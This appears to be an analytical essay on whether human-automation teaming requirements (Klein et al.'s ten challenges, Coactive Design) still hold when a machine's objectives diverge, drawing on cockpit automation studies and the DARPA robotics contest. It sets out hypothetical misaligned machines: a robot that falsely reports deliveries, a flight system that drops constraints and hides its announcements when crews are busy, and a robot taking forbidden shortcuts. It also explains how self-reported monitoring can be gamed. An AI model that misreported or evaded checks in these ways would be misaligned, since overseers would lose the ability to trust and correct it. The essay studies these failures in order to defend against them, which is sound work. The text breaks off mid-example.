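# Team-player requirements for automation when the machine's objectives may diverge

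## What the team-player requirements ask for and what they assume

Human-automation teaming is the study of how people and machines work together when each depends on what the other does. Its usual subjects are a flight crew and an autopilot, an operator and a search robot, or a planner and a software agent. In this field, an agent is any machine or program that acts with some independence. The field grew partly out of disappointment with function allocation, the older practice of dividing tasks between people and machines according to what each does well. Handing a task to a machine tends to change the task. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, compare this to a five-year-old helping with the dishes. The adult washes less but supervises more, and may be no less busy.

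In the early 2000s, researchers in this field began to write down what a machine must do to be a good partner. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the automated agents are doing and what they will do next. Directability lets users redirect the machines fluently when they see a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods complained that investigators blame "human error" when a system of people and machines fails, although many such systems work only because people adapt to "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents". They propose better design as the remedy, so "uncooperative" here describes a machine that nobody built to share its state or take correction. Most of the literature that followed did not address the separate problem of a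 machine that works against its user.

### Joint activity and its four requirements

Two years later, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich published the best-known list, ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They based it on an account of how people coordinate, which four of the five explained more fully in the *Common Ground* chapter. Both works start from the linguist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation.

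Klein and colleagues use "joint activity" to mean work in which each party's actions depend on the other's and the parties intend to work together. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in joint activity, and neither are two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end. People can intend to work together without goodwill. Klein and colleagues list coercion among the reasons people enter joint activity, as when a boss assigns the group, and they count two people in an angry argument as partners for as long as both want the argument to continue.

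Joint activity among people has four requirements, and the other three rest on the Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to coordinate, to align goals to some degree, to repair misunderstandings and to signal withdrawal. The parties have to keep renewing it. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a two-car convoy, an example adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way, and Alice, who does, is going in the same direction. Bob can follow her only if she knows he is behind her, slows down and gives up the shortcuts she would take alone. Suppose a third person arranges this and Bob never hears Alice agree. When she turns down several side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and stop following her, while she circles back to look for him. If they had made the agreement face to face, each would have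 been obliged to signal the other before heading off alone.

Teams also need mutual predictability, because people can plan their own part only if they can tell roughly what the others will do. Experienced teams achieve this through shared knowledge and habits built up over time. Organizations with high turnover use written procedures instead. Mutual directability is each party's ability to redirect the others as conditions and priorities change.

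The remaining requirement is common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep up to date. Klein and colleagues insist that the parties must keep testing and repairing it because it erodes during the work. In one of their examples, researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing during a flight simulation. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would make the wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was working hard to keep the aircraft level, but he was managing, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

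Everyone in that cockpit was honest and wanted the same thing, as in nearly all the breakdowns in the chapter. This explains why the authors recommend remedies such as saying more, checking what the other party understood, and explaining the purpose behind a request. However, their list of what partners need to know about each other also includes each participant's goals and "their commitment to the success of the team activity". Colleagues can usually assume that they share goals and are committed to the team, but somebody has to find out whether this is true of a machine.

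### The ten challenges

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. Each also assumes something about what the machine is trying to achieve, though rarely explicitly.

1. Basic Compact. The agent must understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, help maintain common ground, and signal if it cannot or will not take full part. The authors presume that an agent which accepts the goals does so sincerely.
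2. Adequate models. The agent must model the other participants' intentions and actions: whether they are in difficulty, what has blocked them, how they have adapted. It is supposed to use that knowledge to help them, though the same model would also show it what they are likely to overlook.
3. Predictability. People and agents must be able to predict one another, so the agent should act "neither capriciously nor unobservably". The danger the authors have in mind is complexity, since a machine that adapts to its user becomes harder to anticipate. They do not consider one that behaves regularly until it has something to gain by stopping.
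4. Directability. People must be able to adjust what the agent does as the situation changes. This challenge takes the least for granted about the agent's aims, because the mechanism the authors recommend, a policy enforced from outside, does not need the agent's cooperation.
5. Revealing status and intentions. The agent must make its targets, capacities, changes and upcoming actions obvious to the people who supervise it; pilots baffled by their flight computers are the standing example. What it displays had better be what it is pursuing.
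6. Interpreting signals. The agent must read the signals that people give, down to pauses and a quickened pace. The authors expect a machine that understands people better to serve them better.
7. Goal negotiation. When circumstances change, the agent must convey its current and potential goals so that the right people can take part in revising them. The negotiation is worth having only if the goals on the table are the ones that drive the agent's behavior.
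8. Collaboration. Planning software must treat understanding, problem solving and execution as tentative and open to revision, where older planners took in a set of goals and returned a finished plan. Give-and-take of this sort presumes that both sides want a plan that serves the team.
9. Attention management. The agent must point people to the changes that matter without drowning them in messages, and must speak up when it nears the limit of what it can handle. It thereby chooses what they look at, on the presumption that it chooses by what they need to know.
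10. Cost control. All parties must keep the effort of signaling and monitoring down. This is sound economy if the partner can do without the monitoring.

Controlling the costs of coordination looks like the most harmless of the ten requirements, but it may hold up worst when a machine's aims differ from the team's. Klein and colleagues describe how a team that builds common ground comes to speak in shorthand and spends less effort on clarifying and explaining, and they take this as a sign that the team works well. That is surely true for people who share an aim. But Klein and colleagues also count monitoring the other party's status among the costs. When the partner's aims differ, a team that monitors less is cutting back on the activity that might reveal the difference, and a long run of smooth cooperation makes this look safe.

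### Observability, predictability and directability

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) criticized earlier models of teamwork as hard to turn into software, and reduced the ten challenges to three properties that an engineer can specify. Bradshaw and Feltovich co-wrote both this work and the one that set out the ten challenges, so they were revising their own ideas. The three definitions follow, each with the challenges that the property covers.

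| Property | Definition in *Coactive Design* | Challenges it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Making pertinent aspects of one's status, and one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others | 5 (revealing status and intentions), 6 (interpreting signals), 9 (attention management) |
| Predictability | Acting predictably enough that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when considering their own | 1 (Basic Compact), 2 (adequate models), 3 (predictability) |
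| Directability | Being able to direct the behavior of others and to take direction from them | 4 (directability), 7 (goal negotiation) |

Challenge 8 has no row because Johnson and colleagues consider the collaborative approach present throughout the method. They do not directly address challenge 10, but they expect their analysis to help designers put effort where it is worthwhile.

In 2004 the Basic Compact was the commitment that everything else depended on. Ten years later it appears as one example of an agreement made in advance, which is one means of being predictable. This change is reasonable if the aim is to build a robot, since an engineer can specify a display or a command but has no obvious way to specify a commitment. But the acceptance of joint goals is no longer treated separately, so a designer who works through the three properties will not come across it.

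The properties also apply to both the person and the machine. Observability includes the ability to read other people's signals. Directability includes the machine's ability to direct the person, either by explicit command or by subtler means, such as a suggestion or a warning expected to change what the person does. Johnson and colleagues point out that challenge 4 had covered only the agent's ability to take direction. The extension makes sense, because a rescue robot that detects a hazard its operator cannot see should be able to tell the operator to stop. But it also makes influence over the operator a design goal, and whether a warning is useful or manipulative then depends largely on the machine's objectives.

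Delegation creates the need for direction. In an example from *Coactive Design*, a blind person relies on a guide dog, which creates a new need to control where the dog leads. The designer has to decide how much of each property a given relationship needs, which Johnson and colleagues do with a table of who can support whom. They warn against simply maximizing all three properties, since too much information can be as bad as too little.

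There is good reason to think these are the right properties for machines that are merely opaque. Johnson and colleagues see all three at issue in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out commands, had trouble working out why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over the actions that only it could perform. Nothing in this account suggests that the robot was pursuing some other end, and better displays and controls would have solved most of these problems.

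The three properties describe how to support a partnership that already exists, but they give no reason to believe that the parties are on the same side. *Coactive Design* illustrates this with a locomotive coupled to a cargo car. To move freight, the car needs the engine's power and the engine needs the car's capacity. If they had no shared job, as the paper notes, the engine could simply leave without the car. The paper concludes that it defines interdependence only on the assumption of joint activity.

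### The agent must "accept" the goals

The assumption is easiest to see in the wording of challenge 1, which requires an agent to understand and accept the joint goals. Klein and colleagues repeat the two verbs in their chapter and add that all parties must be reasonably confident that the others will carry out their responsibilities. A person can test an agent's understanding by asking questions or setting a task. Acceptance is harder to test, and none of the ten challenges includes a way to check it.

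People come closest to checking the compact by watching for signs that a partner has withdrawn. In conversation, these signs are missing turns, making no effort to clear up a misunderstanding, and showing no interest. Klein and colleagues observe that the quality of the signs varies between activities. A relay runner who refuses the baton has plainly left the team. In a football game, so much of the coordination happens out of view that it can be quite hard to know whether the compact still holds. On the highway, they write, it is perhaps easier to verify that the compact has broken down than that it is being kept, because a driver who is keeping to it just looks like "nothing unusual".

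The remark about the highway deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Tailgating is evidence that a driver has stopped cooperating, but ordinary driving is weak evidence of a commitment to cooperate, because a driver who plans to cut in half a mile ahead also drives normally until then. Similarly, a conversation partner who takes turns and repairs misunderstandings may be engaged or may just be good at conversation, and machines have become very good at it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI tool's agreement, however fluent, may reflect how its developers trained it.

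Klein and colleagues take from Clark a "joint action ladder" with four rungs: the recipient of a message attends to it, perceives its contents, understands it and acts on it. Success on a higher rung is evidence of success on the lower ones, so a machine that does as it is told has presumably understood the instruction. The ladder does not cover why the machine complied, or whether it would comply with the next instruction if nobody were watching. Those are questions about commitment, which belongs to the Basic Compact.

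Disobedience is not a reliable sign of bad faith either. In *Bad AI, Good AI*, Mirsky (2025) writes that research on human-robot and human-AI teams commonly assumes artificial teammates should be compliant and obedient. The paper questions this assumption with the example of a guide robot that can "intelligently disobey". A good guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. An operator who judges only by compliance would therefore reject a machine that had just prevented an accident, and would also accept one that was obeying only until it had a chance to act on different objectives.

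The requirements do allow for some divergence in objectives. Under challenge 1, an agent must be able to signal that it is "unable or unwilling" to take part, so Klein and colleagues anticipated a machine that declines. They also did not require the parties to share all their goals. Highway drivers have no common destination and each cares about his own safe journey. A limited agreement to follow the rules is enough, and a driver rushing someone to a hospital can suspend even that by switching on the emergency blinkers. In discussing policies, Klein and colleagues explicitly mention malicious agents and say that rules enforced from outside will bind them as firmly as any other agents.

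Klein and colleagues also write that breakdowns occur when one party abandons the activity without saying so and the others go on believing that the Basic Compact is in force. This is the closest the requirements come to describing a partner with divergent objectives, but Klein and colleagues treat it as a failure of signaling and group it with misunderstandings such as the fuel leak. A partner that gains by staying on the team while it works toward something else will withhold the signal deliberately, and a rule that it must announce its withdrawal will have no effect unless something else enforces the rule. The "unwilling" clause has the same weakness, because it works only if the machine is candid about being unwilling.

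Klein and colleagues' expectations of future machines explain much of this. They thought that no automation then existing or expected soon could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that later agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does. They expected such agents to be literal-minded, poor at anticipating and insensitive to nuance. Some contemporaries thought even this went too far. The computer scientist William Clancey, whose objection Klein and colleagues report with some sympathy, would not speak of collaboration with machines at all, because he thought a real collaborator has a personal project of its own, whereas a machine has only a task. In 2004 the problem with machines as partners was that they had no aims, so it would have been odd to write a requirement for machines whose aims might conflict with the team's.

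Other researchers made the same assumption. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal, and gives the committee's own opinion that goals may drift out of alignment in fast-changing, adversarial environments. The requirements are still in use. Choudhuri and colleagues, who interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about the qualities they want in human and AI co-workers, cite both the ten challenges and *Coactive Design* as accounts of what a machine must do to take part in joint work. They sort those qualities under four headings. Three come from an established theory of trust, namely benevolence (whether a party means well), ability (whether it can do the job) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). The researchers added the fourth, cooperativeness, and it is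 the only one for which they draw on the team-player literature. That placement seems right, because a machine could meet every demand under cooperativeness and it could still be unclear whether the machine means well.

### Three troubles with a machine partner

A machine can fail its operators because it cannot do the job, because an attacker has compromised it, or because it has divergent objectives. In the last case, its behavior is organized toward an outcome its operators do not want, whether or not it "intends" this as a person would. An operator deciding whether to rely on a machine needs to know what its behavior tends toward, but does not need to know whether it has intentions or experiences.

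A warehouse robot might keep leaving parcels at the wrong bay for at least three reasons. Its map may be out of date. A thief may have hijacked its control software to steal the parcels. Or its developers may have trained it by rewarding every closed delivery ticket, and it learned that dropping parcels at the nearest bay closes tickets sooner. The three cases look the same from the loading dock, but they lead to different reports if the supervisor follows the team-player advice and has the robot report its status. The robot with the outdated map includes its mistake in the report, and a supervisor can find it by comparing the report with the floor plan. The hijacked robot reports what the thief wants the supervisor to read. The robot trained on tickets reports "delivered" because that closes the ticket.

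The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the same distinctions, separating adversarial compromise and misalignment from mere unreliability (CNAS, 2026). Misalignment is the usual term in AI research for a system that pursues objectives other than the intended ones. Compromise and misalignment overlap, because many of the same tools can detect and mitigate both, and a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. Misalignment is harder to anticipate, though. According to CNAS, it can emerge from training with no adversary involved. More capability would be the obvious fix for a robot that cannot read its map, but CNAS says it may make misalignment worse.

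Other writers use "misaligned" more broadly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls an AI system misaligned whenever its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. This includes a model that misses the point and advises someone to walk to the car wash, as well as a model that lies because the lie serves a deeper goal. The definition suits an evaluator who wants to count every departure from what people intended, but it is too broad for judging the team-player requirements because it groups together failures that may need different remedies. The advice to walk to the car wash is a failure of common ground, the kind of problem Klein, Woods and their co-authors wrote their list to address, and a clearer exchange between person and machine would probably fix it. If the machine is lying for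 a purpose, a clearer exchange may only give it more information to use in the deception.

Operators often cannot tell which of the three problems they have, at least at first. But two questions are enough to find out how far a given safeguard depends on the machine's good faith.

Much of the information the requirements provide about the machine is a self-reported signal, meaning that the machine produces it and could shape it. Examples are the status display, the stated intention, the goals the machine brings to a negotiation, and the notice that it is unwilling. Independent measurement is information about the machine's actions from a channel it does not control. In the warehouse, a scanner at each bay would record what arrived there, whatever the robot reported.

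Some limits hold only if the machine cooperates. A robot that stops on command has to receive the command, interpret it and comply. External enforcement is a limit imposed by a component outside the machine, such as a gate at the bay that stays shut unless the parcel's label matches. It works the same way whether the robot has a bad map, a thief controls it or it has learned to close tickets.

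## Cockpit automation that dropped the pilot's constraints

An airliner's flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route and flies it through the autopilot. Pilots enter the route and any altitude constraints, which limit how high or low the aircraft may be at named points during the descent. In a simulator study that Nadine Sarter and David Woods published in 2000, the system discarded those constraints and gave almost no sign that it had. Klein and colleagues retell the episode in their chapter on common ground.

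The pilot is preparing to land on runway 24L, the left of two parallel runways. Air traffic control has cleared the approach and set several altitude constraints, and the pilot has entered them all. An equipment failure then forces a change to 24R, the right-hand runway. The pilot enters the new runway, and the system confirms the change and starts acting on it. The constraints still apply because they don't depend on which of the two runways is used, and a human copilot would have kept observing them. But the designers built the system to delete the previous entry when a new one comes in, so it drops all the altitude constraints, and the only signal is that two indications disappear from the display.

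Klein and colleagues report that 4 of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what the system had done. The other 14 noticed at some point, but only two of them recovered before the aircraft violated the constraints.

Klein and colleagues treat this as a case of what they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party believes the other knows something. The other doesn't know it and has no idea that it matters, so never asks, and the first party takes the silence as confirmation. A copilot who had lost the altitudes would probably have asked for them. The flight management system had no constraints and no rule requiring them, so it didn't request any, and its quick acceptance of the new runway looked like evidence that it had the whole plan.

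### Automation surprise

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term automation surprise for events like this, in which an automated system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. The surprise comes some time after a gap opens between what the crew believes the system will do and what it is set up to do. They find the risk greatest when the system acts without a command immediately beforehand, when users do not fully understand it, and when it gives weak feedback about its present and future behavior. The runway change fits this description, although the pilot did give a command and the deletion was a side effect of it.

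According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover the gap when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through an altitude where it should have leveled off, and seldom from the displays. That may leave too little time to recover, as it did for 12 of the 14 pilots who noticed.

The absence of the two indications was technically information. Woods and Sarter would class it as available but poorly observable, because observability depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning from a display. Their test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for, and a blank space informs only someone who already expects something to be there.

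The same result also occurs without deletions. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter deliberately triggered the wrong descent mode during a simulated approach, and 10 of 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its glide path. In a San Francisco crash described in HindSight (2014), three pilots missed a change to a mode in which the autothrottle no longer controlled airspeed. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and struck the seawall. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a Boeing 757 captain reported in 2007 that the first officer had chosen a descent mode with no protection for altitude restrictions later in the approach.

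The deletion rule is still in use. According to Garmin's *Updating the Arrival Runway* (2026), a page of an avionics manual, changing the arrival runway removes any modifications the pilot has made to the arrival's waypoints, such as a holding pattern. Publishing the rule makes the system more predictable, at least for pilots who have read the page and remember it during a busy descent.

### "A powerful and independent agent"

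The runway episode comes from Sarter and Woods's work on the Airbus A320, whose automation they called a "powerful and independent agent". Pilots already talked about their flight computers in similar terms. Woods and Sarter paraphrase remarks they kept hearing, including "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." They also quote a joke definition of an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user must think of it as a "quirky, but powerful, person".

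Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe report similar complaints in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They write that flight management systems rarely malfunction but sometimes appear to "unilaterally decide" to drop points from the route or void altitude restrictions. They asked airline pilots to explain surprises that a properly working system had produced, and received 89 usable questionnaires for each scenario described here. Only 29.2% of the pilots gave consistently acceptable explanations when the aircraft failed to join the approach to a new runway, and 21.3% did when it missed its altitude restrictions. Yet 83.1% could explain why an aircraft overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway. That scenario resembles hand flying, where a pilot who came in too fast and at too sharp an angle would also overshoot. Flight experience did not predict how well pilots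 explained the surprises.

The runway change is harder to explain because the same input can have different results. A change made before a point that both approaches share causes no trouble, but a later one may leave a gap in the flight plan, and the computer may then hold the last good heading. The pilot cannot easily see any of this, so the computer may seem "pernicious", as Mauro and colleagues put it.

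That is a strong word for a computer following a fixed rule. I think it reflects how little the pilots could see, since nothing in these studies suggests that the machine had an agenda. Pilots already feel that machines have ideas of their own when they have none, so that feeling is a poor test for divergent objectives.

### The autopilot that compensated silently

In the second pattern, the automation compensates for a growing problem so well that the crew notices it too late. Suppose ice builds up unevenly, so that one wing produces less lift than the other and the aircraft tends to roll. The autopilot counters the roll, correcting more strongly as the ice grows. Because the aircraft stays level, the crew has little reason to suspect a problem until the autopilot nears the limit of its authority or capability. They may then take over too late or unprepared, in what Woods and Sarter call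 a bumpy transfer of control.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it could no longer keep the aircraft stable, and by then the crew did not have enough time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was badly damaged.

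Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and somebody would have investigated. Norman concludes that the fault lies in missing feedback, not in automation itself. He cites a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The first officer warned that the approach was too low and got no reply. The captain was incapacitated, but he rarely replied anyway, so his silence didn't reveal that anything was wrong. The example supports Norman's argument about feedback, but it also shows that a human partner doesn't always provide it.

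Woods and Sarter think an alarm at a fixed threshold is an inadequate remedy for silent compensation, because designers tend to set thresholds too early or too late, and a sound that accompanies every correction would soon become a nuisance. They want feedback that escalates in stages as the automation works harder. This would require a system that can detect when it is having trouble with a task it has not yet failed, and they leave open how to build one.

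### Which requirement would have prevented each failure

The requirement to reveal status and intentions is the most obvious remedy for the lost constraints. If the system had alerted the pilot to the deletion when the pilot changed the runway, the pilot could have re-entered the constraints before the aircraft reached the first one. A predictable system would have prevented the failure more simply by keeping the constraints until a person removed them, as a copilot would. Goal negotiation would also have worked if the system had prompted the pilot to confirm whether the old constraints still applied.

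None of this helps a pilot who notices too late. The 12 pilots who could not recover also needed better directability, meaning a quick way to restore the constraints. Woods and Sarter criticize the usual provision, which lets the crew switch the automation off and take over the whole problem. The crew then has to handle a deteriorating situation without the machine's help.

Attention management is the requirement that fits the icing case. A warning that intensified as the autopilot worked harder would have drawn the crew's attention to the wing while they still had time to investigate and take over gradually.

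The US Federal Aviation Administration already asks designers for much of this. Under *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, an automated system should keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, report its own failures, and allow manual override. The system had not malfunctioned when it deleted the pilot's constraints, so it could have reported every failure and still left the pilot uninformed. Informing the pilot would have depended on the requirement to show intent.

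### The same display with a different objective

None of the cockpit systems in these cases had objectives that diverged from the crew's. The flight management system followed a badly chosen rule, and the autopilots kept the aircraft level, as they were designed to do. The cases therefore cannot show how a crew would manage with a machine whose objectives were served by a misunderstanding. But one can imagine the same cases with such a machine and ask which remedies would still work.

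Suppose the developers had trained the flight management system to save fuel and scored it on the fuel burned during each arrival. Altitude constraints can force an aircraft to level off early and burn more fuel, so a system that lost them at a runway change would score better. The same two indications would have vanished from the display, so the pilots in the simulator would have seen nothing different, and there is no reason to expect that more of them would have noticed the loss. They might have done worse, because such a system could learn to drop the constraints only when the crew was busy.

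| Remedy | Source of the information | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement that the constraints are gone | Flight management system | Self-reported signal |
| Warning as the autopilot nears its limits | Autopilot | Self-reported signal |
| Separate altitude alert | Altimeter, checked against a limit the pilot sets | Independent measurement |
| Air traffic controller's radar | Ground radar and the aircraft's transponder | Independent measurement |

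Announcing dropped constraints is a good remedy when a badly designed fixed rule drops them, because the rule has no score that the announcement could lower. In the fuel-saving version, the announcement would prompt the pilot to restore the constraints, which would lower the system's score. Training would then favor a system that left the message out or worded it so blandly that nobody reacted. The warning near the limits of authority has the same problem if the autopilot's score depends on staying engaged. A designer could fix the announcement by assigning it to a separate program that keeps its own copy of the pilot's entries and compares it with the active plan. The message on the screen might be identical, but the flight management system would no longer control it.

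An independent check on the machine needs an independent limit as well as an independent measurement. An altitude alerter ordinarily compares the aircraft's altitude with a single figure that the pilot has dialed in. If that figure is the final altitude of the descent, the alerter won't sound when the aircraft breaks the constraints above it. An alerter that took its limits from the flight management system would lose them when the system did. Controllers are better placed because they issued the clearance and kept a record of it. The altitude on their screens, though, normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder, which is independent of the flight management system but not of the aircraft.

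In one of Norman's cases, the crew discovered they were losing fuel from evidence that did not depend on the autopilot's reports. On the flight, reported in 1987, the autopilot was quietly correcting for a growing weight imbalance. The second officer noticed on a gauge that the fuel in one tank was dropping, although he was feeding the engines from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and he saw fuel streaming off it.

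The main weakness of such checks is that they come late. Most of the pilots in the runway study did notice in the end, and if they were like other crews, the aircraft's behavior alerted them. Woods and Sarter want displays that show what should happen next, which would give earlier warning. But a machine's plans are the hardest thing for anyone else to measure, so the display that is most useful on an honest machine is also the easiest for a machine with other objectives to falsify. A separate computer could recover some of the lost warning time by projecting the measured descent forward to the next constraint, without relying on the flight management system's report of its plans.

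A controller who sees an aircraft in the wrong place can only radio the crew, who must then correct it. Hollister (1998) reports a simulator study of A320 pilots carrying out breakouts, in which air traffic control orders a crew to abandon an approach, here to one of several parallel runways. Earlier trials prompted the study because some crews had difficulty executing the order with the autopilot connected, and some newer aircraft types took longer to respond than older ones with analog instruments. Those crews had difficulty even though they had an accurate warning from outside the aircraft and the autopilot had no objective that conflicted with theirs.

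## Coactive design in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge

*Coactive Design*, by Johnson and colleagues, presents a method for designers who decide what a machine will do by itself. The method turns a list of tasks into a specification of what the person and the robot must be able to see, expect and change. Johnson and colleagues applied it in 2013 in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest for simulated disaster-response robots held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and their team won.

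### Capacity, and what happens without it

The method starts from capacity, which is everything inherent that an entity needs to perform an activity competently by itself. To fetch a soda, a robot needs skills, such as planning a path and opening the refrigerator, and knowledge, such as where the refrigerator is and which can to take. It also needs energy and time, so a robot with a nearly flat battery lacks the capacity to fetch the soda, however well it grips a can.

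An entity is dependent if it lacks a capacity required in a given context, and independent if it has that capacity. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. The designer has to create these relationships.

Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work cannot be done without managing them. For example, a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. Other dependencies are soft, meaning help is optional but makes the work faster, safer or more robust. The paper's examples are remarks such as "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain". Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

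Although the paper doesn't discuss it, this distinction implies that a machine with divergent objectives could most easily leave out the kind of help that makes a team great. Everyone knows when a partner withholds required help because the work stops, but if it withholds a warning, the work continues and its silence looks the same as having nothing to report.

### The interdependence analysis table

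The designer begins with an ordinary task analysis, breaking the job into tasks and subtasks, then lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing, perceiving, deciding or acting, beside it. The remaining columns show different ways to divide the roles. Each alternative has a performer, who does the subtask, and one or more supporting team members. With one robot and one operator there are two alternatives, since either can perform while the other supports.

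The designer then colors each cell. A color has one meaning for a performer and another for a supporter.

| Color | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help, for example by lifting part of a load |
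| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

The designer looks in the finished pattern for gaps in capacity that others can fill, unreliable performers that others can back up, and overlaps that offer a chance to work better together. Each relationship the designer decides to support produces requirements for observability, predictability and directability.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this step with a robot from a 2001 thesis by T. W. Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but was less reliable at judging whether it could drive through one. To help with that judgment, a person had to see the obstacle (observability), and the person's answer had to change what the robot did (directability). The robot also had to ask before proceeding whenever it needed help (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.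 If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

After choosing mechanisms like this one, the designer has to check how each affects the rest of the system. A new mechanism can create dependencies or remove someone's opportunity to help, so the designer may have to return to the table several times.

### The contest

DARPA wanted robots that could help people after disasters. In the virtual round, each team remotely operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In one task, the robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris. In another, it had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. It also had to get into a vehicle, drive along a road with obstacles and get out again. Teams attempted five variations of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt, without knowing the details beforehand. DARPA imposed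 a network delay of at least half a second and limited the data link to encourage autonomous solutions.

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified from 126 initial entries. The winning team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich worked. It scored 52 of a possible 60 points, against 39 for Worcester Polytechnic Institute in second place and 34 for MIT in third. The IHMC and Worcester robots each fell 12 times, while those of the other seven ranked teams fell between 16 and 29 times.

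The IHMC team chose to design for a partnership between robot and operator and to accept the penalty for using more bandwidth. The team scored 95 for economical use of bandwidth, against a best score of 99, so the penalty was small.

The team left recognizing the hose to the operator, who could do it easily and, the team believed, more reliably than any algorithm it could write. The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan its steps. When the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could drag it back. The operator made 34 such adjustments over five hose runs.

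The operator also steered the robot's arms by moving virtual ones, which turned green if the robot could reach the position and red if it could not. The operator used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands. The team kept the older joint-by-joint control for the remaining 1%, and would have failed three of the five runs without it.

### The row for positioning the hand

Grasping the hose required positioning the robot's hand. The robot or the operator could do this, but neither was fully reliable, so both were rated yellow as performers. Both were also rated yellow as supporters. The operator could help the robot by updating the position of the hose, and better controls could help the operator move the hand. The row therefore implies a design that keeps both options open and lets each party see, anticipate and correct what the other is doing.

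At first the team recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script and played it back, which left the operator no part in the task. The robot could not verify its own grasp, which another cell in the table marks in red, so neither the robot nor the operator was checking whether the hand held the hose.

After what Johnson and colleagues call many frustrating failures, the team made the script run one step at a time and display each action in advance. This let the operator spot a bad grasp, but the only remedy was to abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used about ten scripts in each hose run of the contest, 50 in all, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight.

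### How much credit the method deserves

The 13-point lead is large, and the figures on scripts and arm control show that the operator's involvement often rescued a run. The table's contribution is harder to judge because Johnson and colleagues were evaluating their own method, with one team in one contest, and no comparable team built the same robot software without it. They concede that a creative designer could have invented the same mechanisms unaided, but claim that the method is repeatable and supplies criteria for judging a design. Although the table indicated what would go wrong, the team learned that the full script was too brittle by watching it fail.

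A later workshop paper, *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, describes the approach as validated in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the wider program that included the virtual contest. I think "validated" is too strong. There is better evidence for the more general idea that a robot and a person should share the work. At the program's 2015 finals, according to The Robot Report, Carnegie Mellon's team came third with a division of labor similar to IHMC's, and MIT came seventh with a robot it had designed to be very autonomous. But the fourth-placed team, Nimbro, relied on more direct control by nine people, and MIT had come third in the virtual round, so the rankings do not clearly favor one approach.

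### Every color rates ability

A performer's color shows whether it can do the subtask, and a supporter's color shows whether it can help. Because the paper assumes joint activity, no color shows whether either is willing to.

In an earlier paper on coactive design, Johnson and colleagues came closer to addressing the question. They wrote that an agent needs awareness of interdependence, consideration for it and the capability to support it. Their discussion of consideration included obligations, such as helping with unassigned work and not taking more than one's share of limited resources. The later table has cells for capability but none for obligations.

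A yellow cell, which marks a robot as less than fully reliable, is not enough to represent a robot that is unwilling to do a task. Designers learn how reliable a robot is by watching it work, so a robot that does well in every test earns green, even if it would behave differently when it had something to gain. The method also responds to a yellow cell by adding support, which can fix a shaky grip but does not help when the robot grips badly on purpose.

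A designer could add a column headed "What if the performer prefers another outcome?" *Coactive Design* has no such column, and the entries below are invented. In this example, the developers trained the robot to finish quickly because DARPA's ranking rewarded speed, and the robot learned to take shortcuts. The operator has marked a patch of ground off limits because survivors may be lying there.

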